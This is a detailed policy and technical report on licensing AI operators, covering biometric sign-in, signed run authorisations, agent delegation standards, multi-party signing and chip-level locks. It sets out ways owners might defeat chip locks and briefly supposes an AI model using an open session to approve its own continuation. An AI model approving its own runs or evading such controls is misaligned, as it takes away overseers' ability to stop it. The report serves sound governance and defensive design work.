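Biometric systems need another way to identify people whose fingerprints are worn or whose faces have changed. NIST requires services to offer every user a non-biometric option. An attacker can choose the easier route, so an excellent face check adds little if a weak PIN also unlocks the device.

A team at the Technical University of Berlin showed how weak a short PIN can be. Windows computers use a security chip to slow down guessing, normally to one PIN every ten minutes. The team got round this limit using hardware that cost a few euros and access to the inside of the machine. The worst-case time to find a four-digit PIN fell from 69 days to about 40 hours, according to idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026). For a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted drive, it fell from 19 years to about 20 days.

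The researchers recommend at least eight digits for new PINs. Trying every eight-digit PIN would take more than five years at the faster of the two speeds they achieved. Microsoft now recommends at least six digits for Windows Hello, but an attacker could find a six-digit PIN within three weeks at that speed. AMD, which made the processor in one of the laptops, confirmed the flaw and promised updates between November 2026 and February 2027. Intel, which made the processor in the other, blamed another company's memory chip.

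The BSI study found that a long PIN could still be safer than a biometric on computers without Enhanced Sign-in Security, according to *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (Belfiore, 2026). Ullrich (2026) notes in *SANS Stormcast Friday, July 17th, 2026* that using a face instead of a PIN does not make the underlying cryptographic key stronger. But a thief can learn a PIN without its owner noticing, whereas a biometric sign-in requires the device, and people tend to notice when their device is missing. For an operator licence, it matters more that the engineer can tell a colleague her PIN in a few seconds.

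### Records that nobody can reissue

A service can replace a stolen password or security key, but it cannot give people new fingerprints. The US government faced this problem in 2015, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen its records in a breach affecting 21.5 million people. The government first believed that the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million of them, but later raised the figure to 5.6 million, all of whom had applied for or received a security clearance (Dilanian, *OPM*, Associated Press, 2015). Officials believed that the operation was Chinese espionage.

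According to OPM (2015), the count rose because investigators found fingerprint data in archived records they had not previously analysed, so the agency had been holding fingerprints without knowing how many. A register of AI operators would be smaller but might attract the same spies. It would list the people who could start the most powerful systems and hold biometric data that could be used to impersonate them.

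Engineers can reduce the damage by storing a scrambled template that the service can cancel and replace like a password, though NIST notes that few such products are available. Even after the service cancels a template, a forger might make a false finger from stolen fingerprint images. Keeping templates on operators' own devices avoids creating one large database for thieves to target, but the licensing body then loses its best way to detect duplicate applicants.

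### Guns that recognise their owners

The personalised gun is probably the closest existing product to a machine that works only for an authorised operator. In 2023 Biofire, a company in Colorado, unveiled a pistol that unlocks when it recognises an authorised user's fingerprint or face. The pistol does this check itself, without consulting a register. Sensors in the grip keep it unlocked while the user holds it, and it locks again when the user lets go.

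Accepting either a face or a fingerprint suits a weapon that its owner may need in an emergency, when there may be no chance to try again. Suppose each check wrongly rejects the owner 3% of the time and wrongly accepts a stranger 1 time in 10,000, and that the errors are independent. The owner will fail both checks only about once in 1,000 attempts, but a stranger's chance of success doubles to 2 in 10,000. A scheme for AI operators could instead require both checks, because an engineer who is wrongly rejected can usually try again. That would reject the engineer about 6% of the time, but a random stranger would succeed only once in 100 million attempts.

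The comparison with personalised guns has limits, because a gun's owner decides who may use it, whereas the lock on an AI chip would have to stop even the owner from letting in an unlicensed person. An attacker may also be able to bypass the identity check, however accurate it is. An earlier pistol, the Armatix iP1, was designed to unlock only near a matching radio watch, but in 2017 a hacker fired it without the watch by using inexpensive magnets on the lock inside the gun.

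### Coercion, lending and absence

Even a perfect sensor would accept the right operator if she were being threatened or blackmailed. The US guidelines, from NIST, deal with coercion mainly at enrolment. Staff must learn to recognise its signs and, at in-person appointments, must have a way to flag suspected fraud without the applicant noticing. Nobody is there to watch for such signs when the engineer unlocks a key alone in her office. Some burglar alarms accept a code that appears to switch them off but also calls for help, and an operator's device could do the same. The code would help only if the operator dared to use it, and a blackmailed operator might not want the authorities to come.

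Lending credentials is more likely to be routine. On a busy night shift, a licensed operator might give her security key and PIN to an unlicensed colleague so that work could continue. Requiring a live face or fingerprint would make this harder, but NIST's rule that every user must have a non-biometric option would make lending possible again. A licensing scheme could restrict that option to people who need it and require a second licensed operator to confirm their identity in person. Even a strict biometric rule would not stop the operator from unlocking the system herself and then letting her colleague use it.

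She could also sign in and walk away. At the highest level of assurance, NIST requires users to authenticate again at least every 12 hours and recommends doing so after 15 minutes of inactivity. Under the 12-hour rule, a run from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would need five further checks, one every 12 hours, which several operators could share. But these limits apply to a person's session, and the AI model would keep running after the session ended unless the scheme tied the two together. The inactivity limit is also a poor test of whether someone is supervising the model, because an operator carefully reading its logs might not touch the keyboard for 15 minutes, while one typing emails would count as active.

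An open session is a risk because a program can act in the operator's name while the operator is away. In *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*, the security researcher dirkjanm describes how software in a signed-in Windows session could use the owner's keys without a PIN and without the owner being present. If the engineer signed in on a computer that the AI model could also control, the model might be able to approve its own continuation. Requiring a new face or fingerprint check on a separate device for every signature would prevent this. The scheme would need a camera on her throughout the shift to establish that she was still at her desk between signatures. That would be intrusive, and it still would not show whether she understood what the model was doing.

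## What would a signed authorisation say, and who would sign it?

Once her face or fingerprint has unlocked her private key, the engineer can sign an authorisation for the weekend run. There is no standard form for such a document, but a workable one might have eight fields:

| Field | Example | Misuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer's name and public key | A run that nobody answers for |
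| Licence number | 20417, valid for this class of model | A run by someone whose licence has expired or covers other models |
| Model fingerprint | A 64-character code computed from the model's files | Swapping in another model, or a copy without its safeguards |
| Permitted task | Screen 40,000 compounds, read one company database, no internet access | Using approved computing time for something else |
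| Chips | The serial numbers of 64 chips | Running the job on extra or smuggled chips |
| Start and expiry | Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | A run that continues indefinitely |
| Nonce | A random number issued by the chips | Reusing an old authorisation |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields with the engineer's private key | Forging an authorisation, or changing one after she has signed it |

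The model fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second model with the same one. This makes a substitution easy to detect, but a harmless bug fix would also invalidate the authorisation. The hash covers only the files used to compute it, so if those left out the model's written instructions, someone could change the instructions without changing the hash.

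The authorisation needs a nonce as well as an expiry time, because without the nonce a colleague could restart the job with the same authorisation as often as he liked until it expired on Monday morning.

Anyone can type a licence number into a form, so the licensing body would need to confirm that the engineer holds the licence. It could give her a certificate, a signed statement, valid until a certain date, that her public key belongs to a licensed operator. She would attach the certificate to her authorisation, and the chips would check both signatures.

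The permitted task is the hardest field to enforce. A chip can compare times, serial numbers and hashes exactly, but it cannot determine a user's intentions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the hardware cannot determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. The field should therefore consist mainly of limits that a machine can check, such as which databases the model may read and whether it can reach the internet. It should still include a statement of purpose, because investigators could later compare it with what the model did.

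### Giving an AI agent narrower rights

An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so the engineer cannot list them all on Friday evening. Instead she can delegate, which means giving the agent permission to act for her within limits. For example, she might have permission to read, change and delete records in the company database, but allow the agent only to read them, and only until Monday. If the agent starts a second agent to help, the second should have no more rights than the first.

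*Back to the Future*, a NIST article on agent identity, warns that it has quickly become common for people to skip this step and give an agent their own password. The agent then has all of its user's rights, and the records cannot show whether the user or the agent took a given action. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

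Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), one of the most detailed published schemes for delegation, lets an agent shop online for a user with signed "mandates". AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes the general method, which designers could adapt to other uses. The agent drafts a mandate, and the user sees it on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that the other parties trust to obtain the user's informed consent. If the user approves, the system signs the mandate and returns it to the agent.

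A user who is present can approve the exact purchase, while one who will be away signs an open mandate that limits what the agent may buy. One example in the documentation covers a single pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one named shop and expires after an hour. The open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it cannot use the mandate without the agent's private key.

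When the agent finds the sneakers, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and sends the seller both documents. The seller checks that the user's approval is genuine, that the agent's key matches the one in the open mandate, and that the purchase stays within the limits. If the seller's software does not recognise one of the limits, it must treat the check as failed. The seller then returns a signed receipt, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

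The same structure would suit a weekend AI run. The engineer would sign an open authorisation on Friday, the agent would sign a specific request for each job it started, and the chips would check each request against the authorisation. But shopping is an easier case in some ways, because a seller has a commercial reason to check a mandate in case the customer later disputes the payment, whereas the owner of a locked chip may want the check to miss something.

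AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves two problems for a licensing scheme to solve. First, it does not cover delegation from one agent to another, which is common in large AI jobs. Second, to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, it relies partly on a rule that the agent must not present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule is a weak safeguard by itself, since the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. In a licensing scheme, the chips should keep their own record of the requests they have accepted.

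AP2 allows two bases for trust. The user can hold a credential from an outside issuer, much as an operator would hold a licence, or the company that provides the agent can sign on the user's behalf after obtaining consent. The second arrangement would be convenient for AI companies with many customers, but it would weaken operator licensing. The signature would show only that the company's key was used to approve the run, and investigators would have to rely on the company to identify the person involved.

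### Standards in progress

The formats are still changing. Version 0.2 of AP2 replaced the "intent" and "cart" mandates described in earlier documentation with open and closed mandates for checkout and payment. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would use AP2 and a related Mastercard design as starting points for payment standards. It also set up a group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. That group is working on how a service can verify that an agent acts for a particular person and within agreed limits, a check that an operator licensing scheme would also need.

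US government work is at an earlier stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to link its identity to a human's, and whether to tie the agent's identity to particular hardware. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" ("SI").

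The NIST project will at first cover only agents that businesses run on systems they control, and will leave out agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start, but a licensing scheme would exist largely to deal with people who do not want to cooperate.

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) is the closest proposal to a hardware-enforced authorisation. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. Das is an independent inventor, and the draft will expire in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

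Das argues that permission to run a model should not count as permission for everything the model tries to do. In the draft's design, the system holds each consequential action until it has passed two checks. First, a protected part of the hardware or software examines the action and issues a permission for that action alone. Immediately before the action takes effect, a separate component, such as the one that sends payments, checks the permission again and uses it up. If either check fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

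Suppose an agent has permission to refund 500 dollars to one customer. If someone changes the amount to 5,000, the request's hash changes and the second check fails. The draft lists 30 possible fields for such a request, including the model, the tool, the purpose, the destination, a nonce and an expiry time.

Das would also apply the method to AI chips. A chip could finish a calculation but keep the result in protected memory until the second check succeeded. For the weekend run, this might work better than a chip lock that prevents the calculation altogether, because the chips could continue to screen compounds while holding back the messages the model was using to probe outside computers. But somebody would have to define an acceptable message for every kind of job. The draft describes sample code that anyone can run, which shows that software can carry out the checks, but not that a chip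 could enforce them against its owner.

A second Internet-Draft, the IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), requires an authorisation to state what the agent may do, what limits apply, and how long the permission lasts. These drafts and AP2 agree fairly well on what an authorisation should contain, but they do not specify who should be allowed to issue one, which is the main concern of a licensing law.

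Companies already sell products in this area, such as ZeroBiometrics's ZeroSentinel, which the company describes as a way to confirm that a verified person authorised an AI system to do a specific thing at a specific time. Biometric Update's *A standards-aligned cryptographic human-authorization layer for agentic AI* is promotional material for the product, so it is evidence of a market but not of how well the product works. ZeroSentinel operates on the messages between programs and does not require changes to the platforms that run them, so a chip would still compute without its approval.

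### Cancelling an authorisation early

If the engineer lost her security key on Saturday, or her employer dismissed her, the licensing body would want to revoke her authorisation before it expired on Monday.

One method is to publish a list of cancelled authorisations for the chips to check, but an owner could block the list just as he could block a stop signal. The alternative is a dead-man's switch, in which authorisations are very short and the licensing body can stop renewing them. If a cancellation notice never arrives, an authorisation for the whole weekend could stay usable for up to 62 hours. With 15-minute authorisations the limit would be 15 minutes, but the run would need 248 of them.

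The engineer cannot approve a new authorisation every 15 minutes for a whole weekend. A server would have to issue the renewals automatically based on her original signature, and stop if she or the licensing body cancelled it. Much of the scheme's security would then depend on that server. As a compromise, AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

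Fast revocation matters more for agents than for people because an agent can do so much in a few minutes. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to NIST, lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as supporters of measures that include "machine-speed revocation". Revocation must also reach every agent that received rights from the engineer, directly or through another agent. If the chips check the whole chain of signatures back to hers, cancelling her authorisation cancels all the others. If they check only the last signature, an agent three steps down the chain could keep working for someone who no longer has a licence.

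### Requiring more than one signature

If only one person has to sign, one theft, bribe or careless click is enough to start a run. Quorum signing requires several independent key holders to approve the same statement. For a risky run, the engineer, her company's safety officer and an outside inspector might each hold a key, and the chips might require any two of the three signatures. The signers would not need to be in the same place. The chips would store the three public keys and use them to check that at least two of the holders had signed the same text with the same nonce.

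The choice of rule affects both security and reliability. Suppose that each signer is available 90% of the time, that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key, and that all these events are independent:

| Rule | Chance that enough signers are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One signer only | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | About 3 in 100 |
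| Any two of three | 97.2% | About 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 72.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Two of three is better than a single signer on both counts, but the advantage shrinks if the events are not independent, for example because all three signers keep their keys in the same office or use the same software. Under a simple two-of-three rule, the engineer and the safety officer, who work for the same company, could also outvote the inspector every time. A regulator could prevent this by making the inspector's signature compulsory, but that would give the inspector a veto.

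Proposals to share control of AI in this way go back several years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) called the idea "shareable execution control" and gave the example of a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. It also described a hypothetical case in which two research institutes, worried about each other's plans, agree to give each other some control over their use of a technology.

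Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to large training runs, with digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the use of large amounts of computing power. They noted that some details of a run could be commercially or personally sensitive. This is a serious difficulty, because signers cannot judge a run without knowing a lot about it, and they may include a competitor or a rival government.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers several rules for how many governments must sign a licence. The chips could require a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, no single government could cut off chip owners, but the most permissive government would in effect set the standard. If all must sign, the strictest government would set it, and any government could stop a rival's research by refusing to sign.

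### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent, while Ansari compares joint control of training runs to a different safeguard, the two-person rule. A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that the troops guarding it cannot open until they receive a code from higher command. The two-person rule is a working procedure that forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or its launch controls, and requires both people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

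Chips could copy the lock fairly directly by refusing to run without the right signatures. The two-person rule is harder to copy because it depends on what the signers know. A missile officer can see a colleague reach for the wrong switch, but an inspector asked to approve three months of training on 50,000 chips cannot tell from the form whether the model will be dangerous, and the developer may not know either. A second signature from someone who lacks the time or knowledge to examine the request helps protect against a stolen key but does little to prevent a bad decision.

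The military also makes this kind of decision very rarely, so it can use slow procedures and practise them constantly. A quorum for AI would be easier to justify for a few exceptionally large or risky runs each year than for everyday work.

### Delay and deadlock

Waiting half an hour for a second signature would add less than 1% to a 62-hour run, but the same wait could be harmful if a hospital needed to restart a system in an emergency. Ansari lists delay among the unsolved problems of joint control, along with managing the keys, choosing the signers and dealing with a signer who does not respond.

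No default is safe when a signer doesn't respond. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can get a run approved by making a signer unreachable. Counting silence as refusal lets a signer block a run without giving a reason, and an illness or a lost key would also block it. Deputies would reduce the problem, but each deputy holds another key that could be stolen.

As with the identity check, a scheme could make a run easier to stop than to start, by requiring two signatures to start or extend it but only one to end it. An absent colleague would then never prevent a shutdown. A disgruntled signer could stop legitimate work more easily, but this is usually less dangerous than being unable to stop a run, although stopping a long training run could still be expensive.

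Disagreement between governments could last much longer than an illness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report on flexible guarantees, considers supermajority voting and ways to keep existing rules in force for longer while the parties disagree. The main report suggests permanently allowing chips to do small or demonstrably safe jobs, even after a licence has expired. A deadlock would then affect ordinary users less. But the report warns that nobody could reliably force owners to update this permanent allowance, so a loophole in it might never be closed.

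### Signing without understanding

Even if the engineer used her private key herself, her signature does not prove that she read the request, understood it or saw an accurate version of it.

The last of these failures can defeat even a quorum. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. It displayed a routine transfer, but the data the signers signed gave the hackers control of the funds. All the signatures were genuine, and adding more signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same page.

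An AI authorisation would be open to the same attack because people cannot interpret its most important parts. The engineer will not recognise a 64-character model fingerprint, so she depends on her screen to translate it into a name such as "compound screener, version 4". If the screen shows the wrong name, she will sign for the wrong model.

AP2 deals with part of this risk by forbidding language models from running the Trusted Surface. Ordinary, predictable code must handle the display, because the agent that drafts the mandate might misstate it. But in AP2's sample request for a rabbit costing $150, the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed are separate pieces of data. Unless the software checks that they match, the screen could show the rabbit while the user signs for something else. To prevent this, an operator's signing device would need to generate its display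 directly from the data it was about to sign.

An accurate screen helps only if people read it. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user starts to click "allow" automatically. It compares this to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends the owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one. An attacker breached Uber this way in 2022, when a contractor eventually accepted a request.

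The comparison is plausible, but NIST's article reports no experiment on people who supervise agents. Das makes a similar point, arguing that a person who approved 93% of permission requests was not really authorising each act. The high approval rate alone does not prove this, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A better test would be to plant a few dangerous requests among the routine ones and count how many the operator refused. A licensing body could include this test in its practical exam and repeat it at work.

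### How often should the operator sign?

An engineer cannot sign every action of an agent that takes thousands of steps. If the agent takes 5,000 steps over the weekend and she spends 30 seconds on each, she will need almost 42 hours to approve them all. If she supervises 100 such agents, she will need about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work, for a single weekend. In practice she would stop reading, and the records would contain thousands of approvals for actions she had not reviewed.

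Signing once for the whole run takes the engineer very little effort, but it leaves the agent free to do anything the limits allow. NIST mentions a middle option in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance. The agent would ask again only when it needed to depart from the plan. The plan would have to be broad enough to avoid the stream of requests, but a broad plan would give the agent nearly as much freedom as a single signature.

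Even a careful plan can allow dangerous combinations of actions. A commenter on NIST's article observed that each authorisation can be valid while the run as a whole drifts from what the person intended. For example, the plan might allow the agent to read confidential test results and to email a supplier. Each permission is sensible, but together they let the agent send the results to the supplier. To catch this, the software would have to track where data came from as well as which actions the agent took.

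Machines should probably enforce the routine limits, with signatures saved for decisions that change the risk. The engineer would sign once on Friday. She would have to sign again before the agent could get internet access, use more chips or run with fewer safeguards, and the most serious of these changes would also need a second person's signature. That might mean three or four requests in a weekend, few enough for her to read each one properly. While a request was pending, the agent should be able to continue with work she had already approved. If refusing a request would halt the whole job and waste the weekend, she would have a strong reason to approve it.

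## How can a chip refuse to run without a licence?

The engineer's signed authorisation is only a file, and an ordinary AI chip runs whatever its owner loads without checking for it. Someone has to build in that check and make it hard to remove. Published designs put the check in one of three places: the chip's firmware, thousands of small circuits spread through the chip, or a second processor between the chip and the outside world.

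### A lock in the firmware

The simplest design, Petrie's firmware lock of 2024, needs no new hardware because the manufacturer adds it to existing chips with an update. Each licence that the regulator signs contains the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.7 to 2.0 billion cycles a second would use these up in about six to seven days of continuous running.

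Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The meter is simple, but it counts harmless and dangerous work alike. The owner gains little by slowing the clock, because at half speed the licence lasts twice as long but the chip does roughly the same total work.

The lock works in five steps:

1. The chip starts and completes secure boot.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory and checks it.
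3. If it finds no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it receives one.
4. If it finds a valid licence, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Step 2 consists of four checks. The device number must match the chip. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible value, so a negative number fails. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. An owner who swapped in a different public key would change the firmware, and the chip would then fail secure boot.

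The rule about licence numbers saves memory, because the chip has to store only the highest licence number it has used. It also means owners must load licences in order. A chip that has used licence 12 will reject licence 11, even if nobody has used it.

A chip could store several licences in advance so that work continues when one runs out. But when the power goes off, the chip loses whatever is left of the current licence. If that happened on the first day of a six-day licence, the owner would lose about five days' allowance. To save the unused allowance, the chip would need memory that it could update constantly and the owner could not rewrite.

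Petrie roughly estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. This is probably easier than building the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because the licensing firmware doesn't need to tell one kind of work from another. But Petrie did not have access to the chips' internal designs. Two years later, Ansari cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

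Chips already in use are another problem, because their owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty. The lock would work on smuggled chips only if the manufacturer had installed it before the first sale.

### How an owner might cheat

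Each part of the licence protects against a particular trick, and most of the safeguards depend on something else working:

| Trick | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Using a licence twice | The chip records the highest licence number used | The owner may be able to restore an old record |
| Copying a licence to other chips | The licence names one device number | The owner may be able to change a chip's number |
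| Installing old firmware that has no lock | A counter that can only rise sets the oldest version the chip accepts | A flaw in an accepted version stays usable on chips that nobody updates |
| Stockpiling licences | The regulator issues more only after the chip attests that it has used the earlier ones | The owner can still save the latest batch |
| Tampering with the meter | The chip compares several meters and cancels the allowance if they disagree | An attacker may alter all of them |
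| Forging licences with a stolen key | Several regulators must sign each licence | A thief may steal several keys |

Reuse is the hardest of these to prevent. If the chip keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can often rewrite it. Signing the record would not help, because the owner could save an old signed copy and restore it later.

A safer record uses electronic fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100, burns one for each licence and must last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days. The chip could then keep running for up to that long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Shorter licences would make it stop sooner, but it would run out of fuses before the five years were up.

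Alternatively, the chip can require new authorisation each time it starts. It generates a request containing a nonce, the owner forwards the request, and the regulator signs it. The chip therefore doesn't need a permanent record of used licences, but the regulator has to run a service that signs requests whenever a chip restarts.

Nvidia's H100 seems to have most of what the firmware lock needs. Its product documentation describes secure boot and protection against old firmware, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has some secure permanent memory, though it is unclear how much of it is free. A firmware lock does little against someone willing to attack the hardware itself, but Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

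### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip has only one lock, an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design tries to reverse attackers' usual advantage by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

Each block works independently. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce, which the chip sends to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops permitting operations.

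That job must be essential to the chip. A block might add numbers, or send data packets left if their address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If enough blocks stop, data goes to the wrong places and the chip's results are worthless. No single software instruction determines whether the licence is enforced, so an attacker cannot bypass it by skipping one.

The blocks take up little space on the chip. Petrie estimates that a circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. The random number generator adds about 70. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

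Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to hide their power use from eavesdroppers and detect deliberate voltage faults, and Petrie's basic figure leaves little space for either. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't rule out the idea. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip. That would be expensive, but a designer could use fewer blocks.

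The signing workload may be a bigger obstacle. Petrie's paper estimates how many licences the authorities would issue in five years, to show that a random nonce would almost never repeat. A footnote gives the total as 36 trillion, based on 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences a day. Those inputs give only 3.65 trillion. The printed total matches 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used in the paper's estimate of chip area.

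With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authorities would sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. If one secure signing machine could produce 10,000 signatures a second, they would need 24 machines running constantly. Requiring two authorities to sign each licence would double the number of signatures. One signature could cover a large batch of nonces, but each block would then probably need more circuitry to check that its nonce was in the batch.

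The design stores the authority's public key on the chip, but no secrets. The manufacturer builds this key into the wiring, so it can't be replaced. If a thief stole the matching private key, chips with that public key would accept forged licences for as long as they worked. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping encrypted backups in several places. The firmware lock is weaker in most respects, but the manufacturer could replace a stolen key with an update.

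Petrie also suggests mixing in other kinds of block, in case someone breaks the main type of signature. One kind uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits shared with the authority, and each licence must include the 50 bits that the block specifies. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50 bits. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying all of the about 34 million combinations would take more than a year.

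### A gatekeeper beside the chip

The third approach, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, puts the lock in a separate "guarantee processor" outside the AI chip. This processor sits between the chip and everything else, and can inspect the data and instructions that pass in either direction. The processor and the chip share a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the system erases its secret keys and can also burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This response uses separate circuitry so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

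*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses how to build the guarantee processor, which could be a separate piece of silicon in the same package as the AI chip or part of another component. A laboratory could certify it under a scheme like FIPS 140-3, a US standard for the devices that banks and governments use to protect cryptographic keys. Early versions might save time by adapting a server's network card to act as gatekeeper for all the chips in the machine.

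A guarantee processor could apply much finer rules than a meter that counts cycles. If a law required a licence only for very large training runs, each guarantee processor could attach a signed receipt to its chip's results, stating how much computation went into them. The processors would add up the receipts as the results moved from chip to chip, and block an unlicensed run if the total passed the legal limit.

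Firmware updates can also change the rules the processor enforces. The report suggests that the processor might have to install new firmware about every three months, and block the AI chip if the owner fails to update it. This would fix security flaws quickly, but it would also give whoever signs the firmware a way to stop the chip without using the licence.

Ansari points out that one guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow down a chip if all the chip's traffic had to pass through it. Ansari also considers a cheaper option, adapting the performance counters already in H100 chips. These are meant for finding software faults, and firmware can access them, so they would offer little protection against a hostile owner. Ansari would use them at first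 for cooperative companies within one country and keep the sealed processors for international agreements.

The guarantee processor is the best of the three for operator licensing. A security block can only count down and stop, whereas the guarantee processor could read a long authorisation, compare the model's fingerprint with the files someone is loading, and check signatures from more than one person.

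### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a licence can run slowly instead of stopping. The RAND scheme allows it 1% of normal performance, so the 62-hour weekend run would take 6,200 hours, or more than eight months. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of about 100 licensed ones.

If a chip without a licence ran at 1% instead of halting completely, its owner could still save unfinished work, look for faults and load a new licence. But the chip might also have enough computing power to run a small, already trained model, so this limit is better at preventing large training runs than at stopping every harmful use.

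Users could get round the limit by combining many slow chips. RAND's companion proposal, called Fixed Set, would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) predicts that this would block DiLoCo, a method of training one model on chips at distant sites. Ansari's survey casts doubt on this, reporting that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has worked out which speed limit would prevent frontier training without hindering scientific computing.

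*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University, describes ways to slow a chip by degrees. The team simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted its memory system but not its arithmetic circuits. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The controls needed fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on a modern chip, and settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

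The effect depended on what the model was doing. Shrinking the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, slowed the reading of a prompt by as much as 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed the writing of the answer and barely affected the reading of the prompt. An authority that wanted to slow both stages would need at least two controls.

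Unlike the RAND researchers, Ma and Forzani intend their throttle for a model that someone suspects but cannot prove is misbehaving. The slowdown gives investigators time to look into it. At a fifth of its normal speed, the weekend run would take about 13 days. That is a reasonable response to an unclear alarm, but a weak penalty for having no licence, because an owner could make up for the lost speed by using five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker cannot alter the circuits on the chip, which is what the other designs try to ensure.

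### Intel's experience with locked features

The RAND researchers compared offline licensing with Intel On Demand, under which Intel sold some of its Xeon server processors with certain features switched off, including circuits that speed up data compression and encryption. Customers could pay once to turn a feature on permanently or pay according to use. An Intel engineer said in HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) that customers often did not know at first whether their software would use these features, and that On Demand let them avoid paying until it did.

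But many buyers felt that Intel was charging them twice for circuits they already owned. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the product's documents from its website. Intel's newer Granite Rapids processors do not have the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, still describes the product as commercially viable, which now looks out of date.

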